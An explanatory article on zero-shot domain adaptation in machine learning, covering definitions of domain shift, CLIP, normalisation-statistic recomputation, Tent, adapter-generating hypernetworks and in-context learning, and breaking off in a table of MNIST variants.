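# Zero-shot adaptation without retraining: what it means and how it is tested

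## What does it mean to handle a new domain without retraining?

Zero-shot adaptation is a machine-learning model's ability to work on data from a new source without further training on labelled examples from that source. It matters when the new data was collected under different conditions from the training data, such as with another camera, with another hospital's scanner or on another city's roads.

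A neural network that reads handwritten digits is a simple example. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. It learns from MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits labeled 0 to 9, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Training means feeding the network an image, comparing its output with the label, and slightly adjusting the weights to make the right label more probable, then repeating this many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network makes very few mistakes on MNIST digits it hasn't seen before.

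Suppose a network trained on the scanned digits of MNIST is tested on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a collection of colour photographs of digits on buildings, with the same ten labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), a paper on adjusting models while they are in use, reports an error of 71.3% for this case. Random guessing would give 90%, so some of what the network learned carries over, but it is far too inaccurate to read addresses. A network trained on SVHN does much better on MNIST, with an error of 18.2%, presumably because training on varied photographs prepares a network for plain scans better than the reverse.

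Wang and colleagues also report two attempts to reduce the error. Their own method, which adjusts a small part of the network using only the unlabelled photographs, failed here and raised the error to 79.8%. A rival method that trained on both the labelled scans and the unlabelled photographs lowered it to 38.7%. Neither method used any labelled house numbers. Whether either counts as "zero-shot" depends on the definition used.

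### Domains as distributions

A distribution assigns a probability to every example a data source might produce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. For the digit reader, $x$ is an image and $y$ is the digit it shows. The training data come from the source domain $P_S(x,y)$ (MNIST), and the model has to work in the target domain $P_T(x,y)$ (SVHN). Domain shift means that $P_S \neq P_T$.

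Training drives down the error on the source,

$$R_S(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[f(x) \neq y\big],$$

while the user cares about $R_T(f)$, the same quantity with $P_T$ in place of $P_S$. A low $R_S$ guarantees nothing about $R_T$ unless one assumes something about how the two distributions are related.

The usual assumption comes from factoring the joint distribution as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between the source domain $S$ and the target domain $T$, but the correct answer for a given input does not, so $P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$ and $P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$. House numbers come close to this, since a picture that people read as a 7 is a 7 whether a scanner or a street camera produced it. Under *label shift* (or prior shift), the class frequencies change, as they would if 1s were more common on doors than in the handwriting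 sample.

Under covariate shift, a photograph of a brass 7 on a blue door has the same correct label in both domains. But MNIST contains nothing like that photograph, so the training data do not determine what a network trained on MNIST will output for it. The network has learned $P(y \mid x)$ only for the kinds of images that are likely under $P_S(x)$. This is also why "out-of-distribution" is meaningful only relative to a named distribution. For example, an SVHN photograph is out-of-distribution for a network trained on MNIST but ordinary for one trained on SVHN.

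### New inputs, new classes, new tasks

House numbers confront the digit reader with new inputs and nothing else. The ten labels and the question ("which digit is this?") stay put.

A handwritten letter K poses a different problem because the set of labels has changed. None of the network's ten outputs stands for K, so it would get the letter wrong even if it could read digits written with any pen and captured by any camera. The model needs some information about what a K is before it can name one.

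A new task changes the question asked about the same inputs, such as whether the digit in an MNIST scan is even or was written with a thick pen. The distribution $P(x)$ is exactly the training distribution, but the correct $y$ for a given $x$ is no longer the one the network learned to produce.

Real tests often combine new tasks with new kinds of input. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of first-person video recorded by young children. The network was trained only to fill in a video frame, given an earlier frame and about a tenth of the later one. They then extracted estimates of motion, depth and object boundaries by slightly altering the input and comparing the network's predictions before and after the change, with no training on any of those tasks. Many of the inputs were also new, since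 one of the motion benchmarks consists of video made in a simulator. A good score on such a benchmark is evidence that the network can handle both kinds of novelty, but a bad score doesn't show which one caused the failure.

### What each setting permits

*Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) and the two papers above define most of the named settings for handling a new domain by the data that each allows. The table adds a column for descriptions, because the zero-shot settings depend on them.

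| Setting | Target labels | Unlabelled target inputs | Description of the target | Weight changes for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Come with the labels | Not needed | Yes |
| Few-shot learning | A few per class | Come with the labels | Optional | Often |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | No | Yes, during training, alongside labelled source data | Not needed | Yes |
| Test-time adaptation | No | Yes, those met in use | Not needed | Usually, often a small part |
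| Domain generalisation | No | No | No | No |
| Zero-shot domain adaptation | No | No | Yes, such as "driving at night" | Yes, before any target input arrives |
| Zero-shot transfer | No | No | Yes, usually the class names | No |

Some rows group together different setups. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, for instance, test-time adaptation includes methods that go over the entire unlabelled target set repeatedly before predicting anything, methods that adapt afresh to each small batch, and methods that learn from a stream, seeing each batch once and using earlier batches to inform later ones. The first kind comes close to unsupervised domain adaptation without the source data. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey of models that link images with text, orders label-free methods by how much unlabelled data they receive, from only class names to plentiful unlabelled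 images. Zero-shot transfer is at the strict end of that range.

Domain generalisation and zero-shot transfer both apply a fixed model to a target it had no data from. In domain generalisation, the developer trains the model on one or more known, labelled source domains that use the same labels as the target. In zero-shot transfer, the model has usually gone through pre-training, a first round of training on a very broad collection of data, and the user specifies the classes to choose from only when using the model.

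### From zero data to unseen datasets

The idea of handling new tasks without training data predates the term "zero-shot". *Generalizing to a zero-data task* (Larochelle, Bengio and Courville, 2006), a set of slides from August 2006, defined a zero-data task as one for which no training data are available. The published version, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008), studied how a model could generalise to classes or tasks for which it had a description but no training examples. It tested this on two character-recognition problems and a ranking problem from drug discovery.

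Later work in computer vision narrowed the problem to new classes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied the case where the training and test classes do not overlap. Their system learned attributes, such as shape and colour, from some animals and applied them to others. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with a table relating each kind to 85 attributes. The system used these attribute lists to recognise animals absent from the training images, without further training.

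In the same year, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, used the now-standard name and formally defined the task. Their classifier $H$ works in two steps, $H(x) = L(S(x))$. $S$ maps an input to a list of $p$ properties, and $L$ finds the class whose entry in a knowledge base is nearest to that list. With five yes-or-no properties (furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous, slow-moving), a dog is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). If $S$ has learned to predict fur and a tail from other animals, the system has a fair chance of recognizing a dog with no dog in its training set.

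The researchers tested this on brain scans from nine people, who each thought about 60 concrete nouns in a scanner. For every possible pair of nouns, they trained the system on the other 58 and then had it match the two held-out scans to the two words. Using properties taken from people's answers to 218 questions about each word, such as "can you hold it?", the system averaged 80.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The held-out scans came from the same person, scanner and procedure as the training scans. Zero-shot learning in its original sense therefore kept the same kind of input and changed the classes, which is the reverse of the house-number problem.

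The term "zero-shot" took on its present, wider meaning with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) noted that zero-shot learning in computer vision usually referred to unseen object categories, and they used the term more broadly, for unseen datasets. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object classes, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The earlier attempt they compared it with reached 11.5%.

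By the 2009 standard, most of those classes did not count as unseen. To build the training set, Radford and colleagues searched the web with some 500,000 queries, which included every common word in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet took its class names. CLIP had very probably trained on many captioned pictures of nearly everything in the test, but not on ImageNet's own training images, with their labels and peculiarities.

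*Learning Transferable Visual Models* treats unseen datasets as a proxy for unseen tasks, but notes that some datasets don't measure a clear real task. Later users of the term "zero-shot transfer" often omit this caveat. SVHN tests a clear task, transcribing street numbers, on a clear distribution, Google Street View photographs. But Radford and colleagues could not say what real task is measured by CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They wrote that zero-shot transfer on such datasets mostly tests robustness to distribution shift. The same procedure therefore tests new tasks on some datasets and new inputs on others, and an average over thirty datasets mixes the two.

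*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) described CLIP as having moved the goal from unseen classes to unseen tasks entirely, a stronger reading than the original CLIP paper gives. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and proposes a separate term for models that can perform any task without being fine-tuned first. Classifying models by how people can use them, regardless of how they were trained, is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether a particular test domain was new to a model.

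### Two papers with opposite rules

Castrejón warned in the lecture slides *Domain Adaptation and Zero-Shot Learning* that many tasks combine these settings and that researchers mix up the terms. Two papers with "zero-shot" in their titles show how much the meaning can vary.

In *Zero-Shot Dynamic Neural Network Adaptation in Tactical Wireless Systems*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues study networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. They trained on signals at one noise level and tested at others. They define zero-shot adaptation as adapting without prior knowledge of the new conditions or supervised retraining, which still allows unsupervised retraining. Their system uses unlabeled incoming transmissions to recompute the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. It then updates a small set of weights to make the predictions more confident and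 their confidence more uniform. Accuracy improved by up to 24% in noisy conditions.

The abstract says this works "without any additional training samples", but the experiments supplied between 32 and 256 unlabelled signals from the target domain. With only 32, the accuracy of one network began to fall in part of the range because so few signals gave poor estimates. The method therefore uses target data, and in the table it belongs under test-time adaptation, the term Wang and colleagues used for their own, very similar procedure.

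*PØDA*, by Fahes, Vu and colleagues, permits and forbids nearly the opposite things. It addresses segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in a street scene as road, car, person and so on. A network trained on daytime images from the Cityscapes dataset scored 66.8 on that dataset and 18.3 on night scenes, on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap between predicted and true regions. PØDA starts from a phrase such as "driving at night". For each daytime image, it shifts the mean and spread of the network's early features until CLIP, whose image encoder the network uses, places the result close to the phrase. The developers then fine-tune the network's final classifier on these altered features for 2,000 steps. They can reuse the original labels because the alteration changes the style of the scene but not its layout.

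PØDA's training uses no pictures of night streets, which is what Fahes and colleagues mean by zero-shot. But the weights do change, through ordinary supervised training. PØDA therefore fails the wireless paper's rule, since it retrains with labels and also relies on a description of the new conditions. The wireless system learns from target inputs, so it doesn't meet PØDA's rule either. CLIP on a new dataset would satisfy both rules.

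Papers also disagree about what counts as an example. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) describes an image classifier that looks up pictures found by searching the web for each class name. The paper argues that this is still zero-shot because a "shot" in this literature means an image annotated by a person, which a search result is not. Even under that convention, the system can consult pictures of every class. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns networks of linked records, is stricter. Citing earlier criticism by Eremeev, it objects that existing "zero-shot" tests on individual records use labelled data from the pre-training graph, which "essentially violates the definition".

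### Why people want it

The most common motive is a shortage of labels. Lampert and colleagues pointed out that there are tens of thousands of kinds of object, but annotated image collections for very few of them. Palatucci and colleagues could not practically scan people thinking about every English word. When a shortage of labels is the only motive, test-time adaptation or unsupervised domain adaptation may be enough, because unlabelled data are often easy to collect.

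Other users cannot go back to the training stage. A company may release a model without its training data, for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and users may lack the computing power to reprocess that data. These limits rule out methods that need source and target data together, including the one that brought the house-number error down to 38.7%. A user who cannot update weights at all can use only the methods in the table rows that end in "No".

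Some conditions are unforeseen or hard to record. Rifat and colleagues cite a radio-identification system whose accuracy may fall by 30% on signals collected days after training. Fahes and colleagues give the example of driving through fire or a sandstorm, where even unlabelled footage is hard to get. PØDA suits the sandstorm well, but only if someone thought to write a prompt for it in advance. An unforeseen condition requires a model that already handles it or one that adjusts when it meets the new data, though adjusting can make performance worse, as on SVHN.

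### Zero examples of what, and unseen by whom?

A report of a zero-shot result should explain both what counts as a new domain and what counts as "without retraining". "Zero" may refer to labelled target examples, to any target inputs, or to examples of a class or a task. The wireless system used up to 256 target signals, none of them labelled. The brain-scan system had no examples of the word being tested, but it did use many scans from the same person.

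When a domain is called "unseen", it also matters which part of the system has not seen it, because modern systems often combine parts with different training histories. PØDA's final classifier was trained without night scenes, but the CLIP encoder beneath it was trained on 400 million web images, some of which almost certainly show streets at night. Similarly, a digit reader trained only on MNIST has never processed a house number before it is tested zero-shot on SVHN. For a web-trained model on the same test, "zero-shot" means only that its developers did not deliberately train it on SVHN's labelled images. Its training data may still have included many other house numbers, and possibly some of the test photographs.

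## How can a model adapt without further training?

After training, a model can adapt to a new domain in at least five ways. These differ mainly in how much information about the domain they use, from none to a few solved examples.

### Features that ignore the shift

The simplest method makes no adjustment for the target domain. Most classifiers have a feature extractor $g$, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer $h$, which turns the features into a label. If a change $T$, such as dimmer lighting, has no effect on the features, then $g(T(x)) = g(x)$ and the final layer gives the same label as before. The method requires no information about the target, but it works only for changes that the architecture or the training data already covered.

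Convolutional networks have some tolerance for changes in position built in. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so moving a 7 a few pixels to the right moves its features by the same amount. A later step that averages over positions discards most of the information about where the 7 was. Capsule networks are designed to do something similar for changes of viewpoint. In both cases, the designer has to decide in advance which changes don't matter, and that isn't always obvious. For example, a digit reader that ignored every rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9.

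The other route is to train on varied data. If sevens appear in training on many backgrounds and in many colours, features that depend on the background do little to predict the label, so training favours features that don't depend on it. *Multi-task generalization and adaptation between noisy digit datasets* found that networks generalised best after training on a rich environment or with a lot of added noise. That fits the house-number results, where a network trained on street photographs did much better on plain scans than a network trained on plain scans did on street photographs.

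Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* how much varied training can help on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 39.2% of the damaged images correctly. The same architecture reached 58.1% after training on heavily altered copies of its training photographs, without adapting to the damage in the test images.

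More training data also helps. A larger network trained only on ImageNet had an error score of 66.6, on a scale where an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. Training it first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures lowered the score to 51.7. Many Instagram pictures are blurred, noisy or badly compressed, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from features that are unaffected by damage and how much from practice on damaged pictures.

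### A classifier built from class names

CLIP can handle new classes, such as the letter K, because it builds its final layer from class names that the user supplies at test time.

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image and a piece of text into vectors of the same length. To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, it uses their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

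which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

During training, the encoders process a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ accompanying texts, and a program computes the similarity $c_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. Only $N$ of these $N \times N$ pairings are genuine. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step involved more than a billion pairings. For image $i$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

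$$-\log \frac{\exp(s\,c_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s\,c_{ij})},$$

where $s$ is a scale factor that CLIP also learns. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own text than to the other 32,767. A matching loss does the same for each text against all the images, and training reduces the average of the two. This is known as contrastive training, because the model learns from the contrast between genuine and false pairs.

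Radford and colleagues chose contrastive training for its efficiency. They had first trained a model to produce each caption word by word, which is difficult because people write so many different things next to a picture. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simple one that predicted a caption's words in any order. Switching from predicting words to matching whole texts to images made learning another four times more efficient.

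To classify a new image, CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector, usually as part of a short phrase whose wording affects the score. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector as well. The probability of class $k$ then comes from the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s\,c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,c_j)},$$

where $c_k$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $k$.

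Suppose a photograph of a brass 7 has similarities of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 to the texts for "seven", "one" and "four", and that $s$ is 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed. The scaled similarities are 28, 24 and 20. Each gap of 4 makes the higher-scoring text $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the next, so the probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%.

The high confidence comes largely from the scale, $s$. At the start of CLIP's training, $s$ was about 14, and the same three similarities would have given 53%, 30% and 17%. The order of the classes is the same at both scales. The probabilities must add up to 100% over the names supplied, so even if the photograph showed the letter K, the probabilities for the three digits would still total 100%.

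The procedure resembles the brain-scan system of Palatucci and colleagues, but the text encoder replaces the table of properties, so nobody has to answer 218 questions about each new class.

CLIP receives only a list of class names about the target. These names describe the labels but not the inputs, so the word "seven" is the same whether the image shows a scanned digit or a brass numeral. The names therefore let CLIP handle new classes, but for new kinds of images it depends on its image encoder, which was trained on varied data and stays fixed.

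### Recomputing normalisation statistics

When unlabelled inputs from the target are available, a network can use them to correct its own internal scale. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values in a standard range. A layer of this kind takes a value $z$ from one channel (the output of one filter) and computes

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \text{output} = \gamma \hat{z} + \beta.$$

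Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. The network normally records $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on the source data and keeps using them afterwards.

Normalizing with source statistics goes wrong when the target has different averages. Suppose a channel responds to brightness, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 on the source. A value of 5 becomes $(5-2)/2 = 1.5$, which the later layers treat as unusually bright. If the target pictures are all bright and the channel's mean on them is 5, a value of 5 is ordinary, but the network still passes on 1.5. Replacing the source mean with the target mean changes the result to 0. This calculation needs no labels and changes no learned weights.

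With only a few target images, the new averages are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend them with the old ones:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T,$$

and likewise for the variance, where $n$ is the number of target images and $N$ is now a setting that controls how much weight the source gets. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the mean in the example becomes 3. If the variance is 4 in both domains, the value 5 becomes 1, part of the way from 1.5 to 0.

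On ImageNet-C, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% when the averages came from all 50,000 images with the same damage, and to 48.6% with just eight images at a time. Schneider and colleagues found that it also improved the network trained with altered photographs, from 58.1% to 64.5%. Varied training alone therefore helped more than adaptation alone, but combining them worked best. Adaptation made almost no difference to the network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, whose error score went from 51.7 to 51.6. In the largest such network, the error score worsened from 45.7 to 47.3.

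More recent tests also show large average gains with exceptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with the same kinds of damage. Recomputing the statistics for each batch of 200 images raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 85.6%. But adaptation lowered accuracy in a handful of the 75 combinations of damage and severity, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. There was little shift to correct in those cases, and averages from 200 images are presumably noisier than averages from the whole training set.

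The method can run on very small devices, but it needs a modification. Before putting a network on a microcontroller, engineers usually merge each normalisation layer into the layer before it to save computation, which leaves no separate $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ to update. *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) instead stores two numbers per channel, the mean and spread that the channel's output should have. The device keeps running estimates of the actual mean and spread and rescales the output to match the stored ones. On severely damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, this raised accuracy by 20.9 percentage points from a baseline of 50.4%. It increased energy use on a microcontroller by 6.8%. Adapting only 3 of the network's 21 layers gave 93% of the benefit.

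Recomputed statistics correct only shifts that show up as a change in a channel's mean or spread, so they do not correct for the neighbouring digits that appear in many house-number photographs. The method also assumes that the batch represents the domain, and this assumption fails if nearly all the batch's images belong to one class. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes reliance on the batch size at test time as unrealistic.

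Many current models also lack the layers that this method adjusts. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, usually use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from each input and so stores no source statistics that could go out of date. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes that methods based on batch normalisation do not carry over directly to transformers.

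### Networks that adjust other networks

Developers can train a second network to compute the adjustment instead of using a fixed formula such as an average. All the training happens beforehand, on other domains or tasks. On the target domain or task, the second network needs only a forward pass, which is a single run from input to output.

In *Feed-Forward Latent Domain Adaptation*, Bohdal, Li and colleagues (2022) designed such a system for a robot that has to recognise objects as it moves between rooms. The robot stores recent unlabelled images, but only some of them resemble the scene in front of it, so a plain average of all the stored images could be misleading. The system instead uses cross-attention, which compares the current image's features with those of each stored image and gives larger weights to the images it has learned to treat as relevant. It then adds a weighted sum of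 information from the stored images to the current image's features. The ordinary final layer classifies the result.

Bohdal and colleagues taught the system which images are relevant by simulating many small adaptation problems. For each problem, they drew stored images from several training domains and a labelled test image from one of those domains, then adjusted the network to classify the test image correctly. They later tested the system on different domains, where it consistently beat a conventionally trained fixed model. It sometimes also beat a version given only images from the right domain, so the human division into domains was not always the most useful one.

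A hypernetwork goes further and outputs weights for another network. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used one to produce small add-on modules for a language model from the description of an unseen task. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, applied the idea to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices,

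$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536. An adapter is the set of these pairs for all the chosen layers. Developers normally train an adapter on examples of the task.

A separate model converts a plain-English description of the task into a vector. Text-to-LoRA takes that vector and a code for the layer to be changed, and outputs $A$ and $B$ for that layer. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a news summary of the work, the researchers trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks, such as answering physics questions, adjusting it until the adapted language model gave the right answers. They used Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model from 2023. On ten benchmarks left out of the training, Mistral-7B averaged 55.8% with a plain prompt, 60.6% with the task description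 added to the prompt, and 67.7% with a generated adapter.

Most of that improvement did not depend on the description. A single ordinary adapter, trained on all 479 tasks together and used unchanged on every benchmark, reached 66.3%. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and got 65.4% for the shared adapter and 66.4% for Text-to-LoRA, a difference that was not statistically significant. By its figures, about nine-tenths of the gain over the plain model came from training on other tasks, some of them similar to the benchmarks. The description does have some effect. Charakorn and colleagues report in a conference slide on Text-to-LoRA that adapters generated from mismatched descriptions scored lower.

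A shared adapter also performed well against generated ones in a later test on models that process sound. In *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a single fixed adapter scored 92.02, while a generator that followed Text-to-LoRA's design and compressed the whole instruction into one vector scored 90.99. The paper's own generator scored 98.35, so the lower score may be due to the compression rather than to generating weights.

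Another difficulty is that a hypernetwork has to learn to output millions of numbers, which takes many training tasks. Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, faced this problem with web agents, language models that operate websites through a browser, because they had only a handful of websites to learn from. Their system, WEBMIX, keeps a bank of $K$ adapters, each trained on one familiar site or design. For a new site, a small network outputs just $K$ mixing weights $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and the new adapter is the weighted sum

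$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,\Delta W_k,$$

where $\Delta W_k$ is the change that adapter $k$ makes to the weights. On unfamiliar kinds of site, a small Qwen model completed 22.92% of tasks with no adaptation, 25.42% with their version of Text-to-LoRA, and 33.75% with WEBMIX.

WEBMIX, however, used more information about the target than a short description. Before the test, an agent visited the new site and attempted one task from the site's training set. A language model then used the visit to write a short manual, and could also read a reference procedure for the task with the answer removed. Nobody trained the system on the site, but a reference procedure is close to a labelled example. Without the manual, the mixture of adapters still averaged 29.17%.

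*Don't Retrain, Remix* also tested redesigned versions of familiar sites, where the visiting agent attempted no tasks. The success rate rose from 18.28% to 27.51%, although an ordinary adapter trained on the other versions already reached 24.27%.

A model can also receive new generated adapters during use. *vSFT* (2026) describes an agent that gets a new adapter each time a supervisor comments on its work. The information about the target then includes human feedback, which many definitions of "zero-shot" would rule out.

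### In-context learning

A language model's output depends on its whole input, so a user can change what the model does by changing the text before the question. This is called in-context learning. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the question and $c$ for the added text (the context), the model's answer $y$ follows the distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$. Changing $c$ changes this distribution, while $\theta$ stays the same.

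The context may hold an instruction, such as "answer yes or no", or solved examples of the task. Researchers usually call the first case zero-shot and the second few-shot. A transformer processes the context with attention, the same kind of operation as in the robot's image store. At each step, the network weighs the earlier parts of the text and draws information from them, so a pattern in three solved examples can influence the fourth answer without changing the weights. This ability comes from pre-training on text, where continuing a list or following a stated format often helps predict the next word.

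Examples don't always add much to an instruction. Abdalla and colleagues report that Mistral-7B scored an average of 55.8% with a plain prompt, 60.6% with a description of the task, and 61.0% with three solved examples. The effect of adding a description varied widely between benchmarks. It raised the score from 49.7% to 58.9% on one test of everyday reasoning, made no difference on school maths problems, and lowered the score from 71.6% to 67.6% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Much larger current models may respond differently.

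Adding examples to the prompt can make results worse. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested how well models imitated the style of authors not seen in training. Putting samples of an author's writing in the prompt gave worse results than giving none, while a hypernetwork improved the style score by 8.5 percentage points over the model without samples. In the web-agent experiments by Ishmam and colleagues, examples from other kinds of site raised Qwen's success rate from 22.92% to 25.42% but slightly lowered a Llama model's, from 7.50% to 7.08%. Those examples showed the models how to operate a website but nothing about the new one.

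The effect of in-context learning lasts only while the model has the context, so the model must process the context again for each new conversation or keep the intermediate results in memory. The computation needed for attention also grows with the square of the text's length.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, used a hypernetwork to avoid these costs. Their hypernetwork $H$ reads a document $c$ and outputs an adapter $H(c)$. They trained it to make two distributions as similar as possible:

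$$p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x).$$

The adapted model answers questions about a document without having the document in its input. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it reached 82.5% of the score that the original model got with the passage in its input. Producing an adapter took less than a second, while the conventional method, which trains a new adapter for every document, took more than 100 seconds and scored lower.

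*Doc-to-LoRA* also reports transfer to a new kind of input. The researchers trained a hypernetwork on text alone, using the internal values of a model that can process both text and pictures. They then gave that model photographs from ten classes, and the hypernetwork turned the resulting internal values into adapters for a second language model that handles only text. With these adapters, the text-only model classified 75.03% of the photographs correctly, where chance is 10%. Pictures were new to the hypernetwork and the text-only model, but not to the model that first processed them.

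### Training during the test

Tent, the method that made the house-number error worse, sits on the border of "without further training". It recomputes the normalisation statistics for each batch of test images and then takes a gradient step, meaning that it slightly adjusts some weights in the direction that reduces a loss. Ordinary training works the same way, but Tent has no labels to compare its answers with. Its loss is the average entropy of the predictions,

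$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k} p(k \mid x_i)\,\log p(k \mid x_i),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Tent changes only the weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalisation layers.

Raising the model's confidence can help because confident predictions are more often right than less confident ones. But the loss falls just as much when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Most of its answers on the house numbers were wrong to begin with, so greater confidence was a poor objective.

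The gradient steps may also contribute less than Tent's reputation suggests. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, Tent improved average accuracy on damaged pictures by 13.29 percentage points, and recomputing the statistics without gradient steps improved it by 12.17. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Rehan and colleagues found a larger difference when they used another network and tested only the most severe damage, with 24.9 points for Tent against 20.9 for their own method.

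Later methods try to make the gradient steps safer. EATA skips images on which the model is too uncertain and discourages large changes to important weights. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's version, its accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of recomputing the statistics alone, so the filter may have left the gradient steps with little effect. CoTTA, which is meant for conditions that keep changing, resets randomly selected weights to their original values at every step so that errors don't build up.

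Whether these methods count as zero-shot depends on what a definition forbids. The table applies four possible rules to the mechanisms above.

| Mechanism | No target labels | No target inputs for adapting | No gradient steps on the target | Learned weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Classifier from class names | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
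| Recomputed statistics | Meets | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| Cross-attention over stored images | Meets | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| Adapter from a task description | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Instruction in the context | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Solved target examples in the context | Breaks | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| Tent and its successors | Meets | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

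Tent takes gradient steps on unlabelled target data, so it qualifies under any definition that forbids only labelled target data. The common definition of zero-shot adaptation and the rule in the wireless paper by Rifat and colleagues are both of this kind. Fahes and colleagues, who allow no target images, would exclude Tent, as would anyone who takes "without further training" literally. Bohdal and colleagues take a position in between. They allow unlabelled target images but no gradient steps, so recomputing statistics qualifies and Tent doesn't. Text-to-LoRA is hard to classify for a different reason, because the language model's effective weights change although nobody trains anything on the target.

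Methods that carry changes over from one batch to the next can also make results depend on the order of the test images, which has no effect on a fixed model. Tent changes the network's weights as it works through the batches, so a different order would produce a different network. Rehan and colleagues therefore ran their main comparisons with five random orderings of the test images and reported how much the results varied.

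## What do MNIST and its variants test?

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Different people wrote the training and test digits, but both sets come from the same collection and went through the same processing. The standard MNIST test therefore measures accuracy on new examples from the source domain, with no domain shift.

Modern networks classify more than 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly, so the dataset is nearly useless for comparing networks but convenient for studying domain shift. A researcher can change one property of the images, test the same network again, and attribute almost all of the extra errors to the change.

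### Six kinds of change

| What changes | Datasets | Target images | New classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | Rotated MNIST | MNIST digits turned by a fixed angle | No |
| Background | MNIST-M | MNIST digits blended with colour photographs | No |
| Colour | Colored MNIST | Red or green MNIST digits, with colour linked to the label | No |
| Image quality | MNIST-C, Noisy MNIST | MNIST digits with blur, noise or other damage | No |
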